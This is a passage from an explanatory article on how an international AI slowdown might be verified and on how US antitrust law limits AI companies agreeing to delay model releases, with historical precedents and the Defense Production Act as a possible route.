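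Inspectors from a rival state would face much more suspicion, but there is a precedent. Under a 1987 treaty that abolished a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors beside an American one in Utah, for 13 years. They watched and could measure what left the gates. An AI inspector, however, would have to look inside the company, at the trade secrets a rival would most like to steal. Amodei's idea of starting with independent evaluators at American companies is sensible partly because it lets people work out how to protect those secrets before a foreign government is involved.

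Some of the tools for restraining China would also help verify an agreement with it. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports three American bills on chips, including the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to include a way to check their location. The act's sponsors want to catch smugglers, but treaty inspectors would need much the same information.

### Antitrust law and agreements between companies

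American law also often forbids competitors to coordinate in the way Amodei wants. He says some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, competitors generally may not agree to restrict what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to delay their next models by three months, a court might treat that much like an agreement among three oil companies to pump less.

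Competitors who agree to slow down would not necessarily be protected by saying they did so for safety. An American society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and an industry could not overrule that decision.

Antitrust law treats agreements between competitors with suspicion for good reason. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay equipment that would reduce exhaust pollution. The carmakers settled without admitting it. If the accusation was right, they had agreed to slow down a technology, and people breathed dirtier air as a result. A rule that allowed AI companies to agree on delays would need some way to distinguish delays that protect the public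 from those that protect profits.

A company can legally decide on its own to slow down, as OpenAI did. Competitors in many industries also write safety standards together, and courts usually accept this if the standards don't serve to fix prices or exclude rivals. The regular meetings under the White House accord are probably legal under the same conditions, but they would become much riskier if the companies discussed release dates.

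To go further, the companies need the government's help. The Justice Department can tell them in advance that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, though customers and rivals could still sue. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can also approve voluntary agreements between companies and give those who take part a defence against antitrust suits. It did this in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. An administration that thinks a slowdown would help China is unlikely to approve an agreement to slow down.

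Legislation would be simpler than an agreement between companies, because Congress could set the same waiting period for every developer in the United States. Chinese developers would not have to wait unless their own government passed a similar law or signed a treaty.
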